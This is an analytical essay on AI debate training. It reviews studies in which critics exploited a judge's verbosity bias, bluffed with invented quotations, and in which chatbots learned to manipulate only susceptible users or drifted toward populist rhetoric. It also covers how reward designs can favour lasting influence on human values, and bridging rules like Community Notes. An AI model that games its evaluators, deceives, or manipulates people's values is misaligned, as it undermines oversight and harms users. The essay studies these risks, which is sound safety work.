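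In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge had a verbosity bias, a tendency to mistake longer arguments for better ones. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding the limit, which kept the game balanced. They think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way, but they accept that the word limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The limit worked because this judge was biased toward length. It would do little to stop a critic from using a party cue, which takes only a few words.

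The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. After the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Allowing the solver a rebuttal made the verdicts more accurate, and the solver's accuracy came close to its level with the standard judge and a single critique. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, so an extra round can help even when neither side behaves well. But while a judge can check an invented quotation against the solution, she has no such text for checking a debater's claim about what loyalty to her city requires.

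Kenton and colleagues worry little about a dishonest critic, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable in mathematics, where a correct solution is a good defence against most attacks. On the car ban, the answer that best survives attack may depend on who is judging. If the critic can stir up the judge's resentment to defeat any answer that favours commuters, the solver will learn to give a first answer that the critic can't attack in this way. The critic's appeals to identity would then still shape the solver's answers after developers had discarded the critic.

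A further experiment suggests that debaters may find it hard to win on merit even when they know which side is right. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this fairly well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn, or its votes too noisy to learn from. In the logistic model, this would make the merit gap harder to increase and give debaters more reason to try identity appeals.

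### Earlier and parallel experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had reported encouraging results with much smaller debaters. Two copies of a model argued about a short story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. Its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with fully trained debaters than with the models they started from, but it did not improve when consultants were trained. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story, while the trained consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves.

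Arnesen and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to persuade in general or only to persuade one judge, by having a second model, GPT-4o, judge the same kinds of contest. Across the stages of training, the debaters' win rates with the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they seem to have learned partly what worked on their own judge. This favours debate, but the two judges came from the same company and may share many leanings. Debaters could win with both by appealing to those leanings, just as a debater could win with two conservative judges by naming the conservative leader.

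The opponent's replies contributed little in this experiment. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both sides, written by consultants that had not seen each other's arguments. Much of debate's advantage apparently came from seeing both cases side by side. That is a problem for the car ban, where the judge may need an opponent to tell her that some of the drivers in the square are frail residents, and must then take that correction into account.

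Wells and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to DeepMind's on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of the results, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the weaker model that was judging by making spurious objections, and the judge hacking got worse. The models could already solve most of the problems at the start, which may explain part of the difference from DeepMind's results. Debate training can evidently improve the solutions while the verdicts become less reliable. This matters less in mathematics, where researchers can check the solutions separately, than it would in a debate about the car ban.

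Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge on coding and logic problems, without any training. They paired five strong models with weaker judges, and adding a critic improved the verdicts in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, treating its opinion as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, a critic should help with the traffic figures in the car-ban debate but much less with the value of quiet streets, where neither condition has a clear meaning.

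### Manipulating only the susceptible users

A debater that can tell its judges apart could make identity appeals only to those who respond to them. The closest training evidence for this comes from chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a few gave them for encouragement. The chatbot also saw some background on each user's character.

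Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. It did so even when the background never described the susceptible users as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and its starting model.

An invented example shows why training favours such selectivity. Suppose an identity appeal raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 80% with one judge in fifty, but annoys the others and lowers it to 45%. A debater that always makes the appeal wins 45.7% of the time, while one that makes it only to the susceptible judge wins 50.6% of the time. The selective debater gains only 0.6 percentage points over never making the appeal, but it loses nothing with the other judges, and a developer who looks only at average win rates would hardly notice.

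Williams and colleagues also tested a political setting, in which users asked about divisive topics in a way that revealed their opinions. The model tended to agree with them before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. The result shows that a model can infer someone's political side from a question and that training will increase its use of that information. It does not show targeting, because all of these users rewarded agreement.

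The precautions the researchers tried worked only in part. Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when three quarters of the data were safety examples. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could still learn the harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In a third setting, where the chatbot had been lying about whether it had booked a flight, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. A filter that removed open mentions of political parties from debates might likewise leave subtler appeals to party in place.

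These users were simulated, and no opponent answered the chatbot. Williams and colleagues point out another difference: a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who score it. It can learn only what works on raters in general, unless they reveal something about themselves when they talk to it, as a judge does when questioning the debaters between rounds. A silent, anonymous judge is less exposed to appeals tailored to them, but can still be swayed by appeals that work on most people.

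### Competing for simulated voters

Later researchers have trained persuaders more directly. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a system that asks for charitable donations and updates an estimate of the listener's personality at every turn. The system earned more reward with this estimate than without it, although Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model had gained little from personal details. Penalising the system when a listener went back on an agreement made this rarer and slightly improved donations. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) proposes rewarding each turn according to how much it changes a simulated listener's belief. A debater trained this way could learn which remark had moved the judge without having to infer it from the final verdict.

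In the experiment closest to a partisan debate, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models write campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies. GPT-4o mini played 20 voters with different personas, who compared two statements for the same candidate. The researchers trained each model on the statements that most voters preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o then checked the statements for populist rhetoric, which sets "us" against "them", and for disinformation.

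| Model | Training | Wins against its untrained version | Populist statements | Statements with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Preferred statements | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Preferred statements and comments | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preferred statements | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
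| Llama 3.1 8B | Preferred statements and comments | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

Before training, the model described a candidate in one statement as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new wording turns loyalty into hostility towards an opposing group, much as the remark about suburban drivers does, though nobody had asked the model for this.

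The increase in populism probably explains only a small part of the increase in votes. In the last row, about 2 more statements in every 100 were populist after training than before. Even if each of these turned a 50% chance of winning into a certain win, the win rate would rise by only about 1 point, and it rose by 4.9. But statements that were already populist may have become more so, which the count would not show.

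In El and Zou's experiment, both statements promoted the same candidate and neither writer could answer the other, so it was not a debate. The model did not know which voters would read its work, so it could learn what pleased the majority but not how to address a particular voter's politics. When real people compared the Llama model's sales pitches, they preferred the trained version 56% of the time, but the researchers did not repeat this test with the campaign statements.

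### From mathematics judges to partisan judges

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained AI debaters to persuade judges with known party loyalties or moral commitments. The argument that such training would lead debaters to appeal to judges' identities therefore depends on several steps, some better supported than others.

The best-supported conclusion is that models find a judge's weaknesses during training without anyone pointing them out. This happened with DeepMind's solver and critic, the chatbot therapist and the campaign writers. It is also fairly clear that some judges have political weaknesses. The models that Elbouanani and colleagues tested were more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing speaker, and human partisans in several experiments moved towards their party's position.

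Such a weakness may also be easier to learn than the merits of each case. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap between rewards on familiar and unfamiliar problems when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on the correct answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every problem, while the mathematical skill needed varies. A judge's party is also the same in every debate. A debater has to learn about traffic to argue for the car ban and about medicine to argue for the clinic, but the same appeal to loyalty might work for both.

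Having a judge compare two answers may not make it harder to exploit. When DeepMind's judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit it faster. Neither solution contained a reply to the other, though, so a full debate might work better.

Identity appeals are much less certain to keep working once an opponent can expose or match them. Capital letters worked on a judge that seems not to have penalized them, whereas a person may resent a debater that keeps bringing up her party. Debaters may also have an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the solver they had told to deceive went back to correct mathematics because that was the easier route to reward. Similarly, a debater may gain little from appealing to the judge's loyalties if the evidence on the car ban is strong and simple to explain, and more if the evidence is balanced and the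 verdict depends on how much she cares about quiet streets.

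## Studies over weeks and models of lasting change in judges' values

The judge in DeepMind's mathematics experiments stayed the same throughout training, but a person who judges debates for months may change, and the debaters could be part of the reason. Training can produce debaters that change their judges even if the reward depends only on the present verdict, in which case a debater in theory gains nothing by influencing later ones. A few experiments show how long such changes might last.

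### How a reward for one verdict can favour lasting influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose preferences an AI system can change. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step for rewards, by adding a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same action can earn a different reward under a different θ. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it first shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points for each new theory it shows him. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps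 ahead.

Limiting the reward to one debate removes the incentive to invest in later ones, but Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon does not remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait wins clicks now but loses trust later, so a system that ignores the future has more reason to use it. A single debate also has several steps, and the judge votes at the end, with whatever values she holds by then. If a debater's opening statement persuades her that a city owes more to its own people than to outsiders, the debater benefits at the verdict, and she may keep that view afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of objective "final reward" because the person evaluates everything by the values she ends up with. They think it gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, and that ordinary training from human feedback resembles it.

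Training can also accidentally reward effects on later debates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change their own future inputs, as a news feed does when it changes what its readers like. In one test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more immediately, but cooperating added a full point to the next reward. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards should defect, and with ordinary training it did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often produced agents that cooperated, because learners that had been cooperating had higher scores when they were compared.

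Cooperation can also arise without selection between learners. Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even though it considered only immediate rewards. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the reward for having cooperated before, and the algorithm attributed that reward to the present move.

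Something similar could happen in debate. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a debater, gives each its own group of judges for a month, and keeps the version that wins most often against a fixed opponent. (A version that debated a copy of itself would win half the time whatever it did to its judges.) A version that makes its judges care slightly more about loyalty, and that argues well from loyalty, will do better by the end of the month. The company would then be selecting for lasting influence on judges, even though it never rewarded that influence in any one debate.

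The company could move the versions between groups of judges, so that each version's influence helps its rivals as much as itself. Krueger and colleagues found that this mostly worked in their simple games but did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers had built into the simulated users a tendency to like whatever they saw, so the experiments show that training can find such an effect if it exists, but not how easily real people change.

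### Removing the incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to stop a system from using such changes. They call part of the world delicate if designers cannot easily write a reward for it and deliberate interference can easily harm it. They suggest political beliefs as a possible example. A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. In the car-ban debate, a debater would get credit only for the verdict the judge would have given with the values she held at the start.

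In the paper's simplest test, an agent hurries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A debater trained with this objective would have no reason to reshape the judge's loyalty, but it would exploit any change that happened anyway and the resentment she already had.

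To calculate this reward, developers would have to know how a judge with unchanged values would have voted. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments generally cannot measure such effects when actions play out over several steps, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. For debate, this probably means a model of the judge's original values, and a debater could learn to exploit that model's errors.

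Values can also drift when no system has an incentive to change them. In the same kind of news simulation, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the change in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed those preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically even when others try to influence them in many directions.

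### Moral views two weeks after talking to a chatbot

The most direct evidence on the stability of moral views comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and another to reason from consequences. In their first study, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

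In half the dilemmas, harming someone produces a better overall result, so judging by rules and judging by consequences lead to different answers. In the other half, the harm outweighs the benefit, so it is wrong by both standards. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma gives separate scores for how much she relies on rules and on consequences.

| Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
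|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on rules (rule-based chatbot) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Reliance on consequences (consequence-based chatbot) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and barely changed the other. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in reliance on rules and by 0.98 in reliance on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large for one session, but the estimates are imprecise because the groups had only 60 and 64 people. For the 0.53 difference, a standard approximation gives a range of 0.17 to 0.89. More than a fifth of the 160 people who started did not finish, and those who did may have been more interested in the discussions.

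A bigger problem is that people rejudged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed. Someone who remembers deciding that it was wrong to sacrifice the hostage can repeat that answer without having changed her principles. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit the effect of memory, but new dilemmas at the last stage would have been a better test.

Their second study partly addresses this by asking about subjects the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the death penalty. The rule-based chatbot led people to rely more on rules, and this increase was associated with less willingness to vote for all 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules worry more about doing harm by acting, and so prefer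 to leave things as they are. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect.

This looks like the case of the judge who votes for a clinic because earlier debates changed what she cares about. The policies came from both left and right, so a debater could alter verdicts on many subjects without sounding partisan. In the car-ban debate, a judge who had come to rely more on rules might oppose the ban simply because it is new. But the evidence is weak. Lyu and colleagues asked about the policies in the same session as the dilemmas, and the figures they emphasise are estimates of only the part of the effect that passes through reliance on rules. They assigned the chatbots at random, but not how much each person relied on rules, so other differences between people could explain some of the link between that reliance and their votes.

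Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also found changes that lasted two weeks. They had 53 people rate from 1 to 9 the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later, while low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

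Extreme first ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation for their results. The average rating did not change for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot, but that average combined high and low ratings, so their movements towards the middle could have cancelled out. The persuasive chatbot also had an inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, which would be surprising if it had deeply changed their values.

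### Learning or manipulation

Lyu and colleagues take the persistence of the shifts as a sign that people had internalised the arguments instead of agreeing out of politeness. That seems reasonable, but both good and bad arguments can cause lasting change. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' study gave reasons, so by Simon's definition they mostly persuaded.

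However, each person heard the case for only one principle, and chance determined which. Someone who became more committed to rules would probably have become more committed to consequences after talking to the other chatbot. Both groups may still have learned something, since rules and consequences both matter. The researchers could have had everyone talk to the second chatbot as well. If both groups had ended up with similar views, their earlier shifts would look like stages in learning. If each group had kept the principle it heard first, or switched to the one it heard last, their values would have depended on the order of the conversations. A debate presents both cases together, which should make people's values less likely to depend on such accidents.

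Carroll and colleagues offer a strict standard for acceptable influence: in every state of mind they could reach, the person must consider the result at least as good as if the AI system had done nothing. Influence that leads a judge to care more about asthmatic children meets this standard if her earlier self would also have been glad of the change. But when the earlier and later selves disagree, the only system that meets the standard may be one that does nothing. They compared eight ways of deciding which self's preferences count, and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

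### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Lyu and colleagues' participants had one long session, but a judge meets debaters many times. In a field experiment with 3,160 American voters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated influence and reported the results in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

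The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would change about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people had heard many of the covert arguments days or weeks before their opinions were measured.

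The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to prompt it. A typical mention took 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The rarity of these mentions explains only part of the weak result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among people who received at least one covert argument because of the experiment.

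The effect did not grow across the weekly surveys. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but their views did not change more. This is evidence against the fear that small influences inevitably accumulate, though it is limited because even the group with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

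A debate judge's situation is much more like the open conversation. Her job is to judge the subject, so she cannot avoid it, and both debaters address it at length. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts the strong effects in experiments with a lack of evidence that AI persuades people outside them. If the reason is that few people choose to sit through political arguments with a chatbot, the lack of evidence is no reason to think that judges, who are paid to do so, won't be persuaded.

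The resemblance is closer for her verdict than for her values. The debates will cover different subjects, and a debater may mention loyalty to the city only in passing while arguing about buses or libraries, which is more like the covert arguments. The judge also knows both speakers want to persuade her, and each has an opponent. Even in the covert group, people became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

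### How small changes add up

A simple calculation shows when small changes to a judge's values would matter. Suppose each debate pushes her towards valuing loyalty by *g* standard deviations, and she keeps a fraction *k* of the accumulated change until the next debate. After *n* debates the total is

*g*(1 − *k*^*n*) / (1 − *k*)

which levels off at *g* / (1 − *k*). With a push of 0.01 and 90% retained, the total levels off at 0.1. At that point she loses 0.01 between debates and the next debate puts it back. With 99% retained, it levels off at 1.0, which would take an average person past about 84% of the population. She would be nine tenths of the way there after about 230 debates. If her verdict depended entirely on how much she values loyalty, a change of 0.1 would raise a loyalty-based case from a 50% to a 54% chance of winning on the logistic model's scale, and a change of 1.0 would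 raise it to 86%.

No experiment has measured either number for debate judges, but some chatbot experiments give a rough idea. The covert chatbot's users heard about basic income in two or three conversations on average, so each conversation moved them by 0.01 to 0.02. In Lyu and colleagues' first study, the shift was about 0.05 for each dilemma discussed. Neither chatbot had an opponent, so a push of 0.01 in a debate seems plausible.

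In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot presented people with a favourable view of social media. This moved their opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101, or 60%, remained three weeks later. If the effect fades at a steady rate, each day retains 97.6% of the previous day's effect. The table applies this rate to a push of 0.01.

| Debates | Retained between debates | Total change levels off at |
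|---|---|---|
| One a week | 84% | 0.06 |
| One a day | 97.6% | 0.42 |
| Ten a day | 99.8% | 4.1 |

The moral study gives similar figures. After two weeks, people kept 72% of the shift towards rules and 81% of the shift towards consequences, so with daily debates these shifts would level off at 0.44 and 0.67, respectively.

A change of 4.1 standard deviations is unrealistic, since it would make the judge more devoted to loyalty than almost anyone alive. The effect of each debate must shrink at some point, because she gets tired of hearing about loyalty or already values it about as much as she can. The lack of growth in the eight-week experiment suggests that this may happen early. Even so, the calculation suggests that the number of debates per judge matters. A judge who hears one debate a week loses about a sixth of the accumulated change before the next one, while a judge who hears ten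 a day loses almost none of it between debates.

### When opposite pushes do not cancel

In the model so far, every debate pushes the judge the same way. If half of the debates, chosen at random, push her towards loyalty and half push her away from it, the average change is zero. Each judge still shifts a little, typically by 0.02 standard deviations with 90% retained and 0.07 with 99%. Different judges shift in different directions, so developers with a large panel could probably ignore this.

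The balance fails if one kind of appeal wins more often, because training then makes that appeal more common. Suppose 60% of debates push the judge towards loyalty and 40% push her away from it. The average push is then 0.002 standard deviations towards loyalty, and with 99% retained, the total change levels off at 0.2. The change is larger if appeals to loyalty succeed more often as the judge becomes more loyal. If each standard deviation of change adds 25 percentage points to the share of debates that push her towards loyalty, the total reaches 0.4, at which point 70% of debates push her towards loyalty.

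Debaters on opposite sides can push the judge's values in the same direction. One debater can defend the car ban because it would bring back the old market, while the other attacks it because it would keep frail residents away from their own square. These arguments may cancel out in the verdict, but both debaters are telling the judge that loyalty to the city is what matters. After hundreds of debates like this, she could be as fair to both sides as before but care much less about air quality. Developers who checked only whether each side won half the time would miss the change.

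### Drift in model judges

A model judge with fixed parameters retains nothing from earlier debates if developers start each one with an empty context (the text the model can see), so the total change never exceeds the effect of one debate. If the context carries over, it can change the beliefs the model states. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests, before and after a ten-round debate with another model. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B each in about a quarter.

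Reading had smaller effects. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and movements, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions, and five other models changed their answers to between 7% and 18%. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts when the texts were conservative. The models' choices of action also changed, though sometimes by more or less than their stated beliefs. The models were debaters and readers, not judges, and newer models have since replaced them. The figures for debate may also be higher than usual because Geng and colleagues chose moral and safety questions on which models often disagreed. Still, the results are a good reason for developers to clear a judge's context between debates.

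Clearing the context does not affect changes that enter through training. Once developers retrain a model on verdicts from people whose values have shifted, debaters trained against that model use the successful appeals more, so people hear more of them in the next round. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not fix a system that has locked in someone's preferences, because a person whose preferences the system has already changed may sincerely ask for more of the same.

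The risk of lasting change is greater if the judge is a model that developers retrain on its own past verdicts. Human judges lose part of each shift in their values over time, but such a model may have nothing to pull it back. If it keeps all of each shift, shifts of 0.01 per round add up to 1.0 after 100 rounds and continue to grow. Mixing older human verdicts into the training data would pull it partway back.

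Developers could instead freeze the judge permanently. This prevents drift, but it also keeps every bias the judge already had and rules out changes people would welcome. If the public later learned that exhaust fumes were much more harmful than anyone thought, a frozen judge would go on weighing them as before unless a debater brought up the new evidence. If people came to care more about children's health for good reasons, evidence about fumes would not make the frozen judge care more too.

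## Formats that reward agreement across political camps, and other rules

A frozen judge keeps its biases, so developers who want to weaken identity appeals may have to change how they reward debaters. One option is a bridging rule, which rewards what people from opposing camps both accept. Under this rule, a debater should gain little from an appeal that wins over one party by angering the other. The best-documented bridging rule in use is the one in Community Notes, which users of the social network X use to correct misleading posts.

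### How Community Notes scores a note

Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other have both found it helpful. To work this out, the system predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

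The first term, μ, is the same for every rating, and iᵤ measures how generous the user is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness adjusted for who rated it. The system infers users' positions from their past ratings, without political labels, and these positions closely match political ideology.

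According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the main conditions for showing a note are that iₙ is at least 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as unhelpful if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

A simplified example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that raters from two camps have viewpoint scores of +0.5 and −0.5, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.1. If 90% of the first camp and 20% of the second find a note helpful, and the rest find it unhelpful, the terms that fit are iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0.7. The note is helpful enough but too one-sided, so X does not show it. If 52% of the first camp and 50% of the second find a note helpful, iₙ is 0.41 and fₙ is 0.02, and X shows it. A camp can't get a note shown just by outnumbering the other. If 90%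 of the raters came from the first camp, a plain average would give the first note 83%, but its viewpoint term would still be 0.7.

The real system also pulls iₙ towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose score would eventually settle at 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.6 needs 18.

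### Accuracy, coverage and gaming

The notes that pass are mostly accurate. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97% were entirely accurate. They also cite two studies in which posts spread 46% and 62% less after a note appeared.

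But X shows only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm, publishes 6%. The delay matters because notes reduce reposts more when they appear early. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note arrived within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it arrived after about 48 hours. Many notes go unpublished because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the helpfulness threshold, and a third had good enough ratings but not enough of them.

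X's Community Notes does worst on the subjects that divide people most. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found false claims on X about the November 2026 midterm elections, and that 93.1% of them carried no note. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour of a rigged count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it. People and AI systems wrote notes, but none passed.

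Agreement may also break down once people can see the result. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status. After a note appeared, users who shared its author's views rated it more favourably, and those with opposing views rated it more harshly. Debate judges should therefore probably vote before they learn how others voted.

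Organised groups can game the ratings. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. X has since added protections. Groups can also try to remove a good note. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day.

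Even honest raters respond to incentives. In September 2022, X began basing users' right to write notes partly on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the minority camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, partly because its members moved towards the majority. They also found that controversial posts attracted relatively fewer notes. If developers paid debate judges for agreeing with the rest of a panel, they would probably lose the disagreement that a bridging rule needs.

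### What AI-written notes have changed

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, while people still do all the rating. A year later, X was showing 86% more notes a day, according to Miller and colleagues. In June 2026, one AI writer run by X's own team produced 52% of the notes shown. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only notes written by people.

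R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. For notes on political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. A typical note of either kind took about six hours to get a verdict, so AI writers have not made rating much faster.

AI systems and people choose different posts, which could explain part of the gap. To account for this, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used 108,169 ratings to compare AI and human notes on the same posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, their AI writer's notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced.

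This is encouraging for bridging rules, because X's team trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful. El and Zou's campaign writers, which learned from majority votes, became slightly more populist instead. The comparison is loose, since a note must cite a source and correct a particular post, while a campaign statement can say almost anything. Relying on a few AI writers is also risky. The news outlet Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, so a blind spot in one model could now affect a large share of X's corrections.

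### A bridging rule for debate

In debate, judges from two camps could vote on each exchange, and each debater's reward could be the lower of its two vote shares. Suppose the debater defending the car ban can choose between argument A, which convinces 90% of one camp and 20% of the other, and argument B, which convinces 52% and 50%. If the camps are the same size, rewarding the average share would favor A, 55% to 51%, while rewarding the lower share would favor B, 50% to 20%.

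The rule also means that the game is no longer zero-sum. Every vote that one debater fails to win goes to its opponent, so the opponent gets 10% and 80% against argument A, and 48% and 50% against argument B. The two debaters' rewards add up to 30 in the first case and 98 in the second. Both debaters earn less when the judges split along party lines, so neither has much reason to bring up party. But both also benefit from avoiding any other subject that would split the judges, however relevant it is, and a model that plays both sides could learn to do so.

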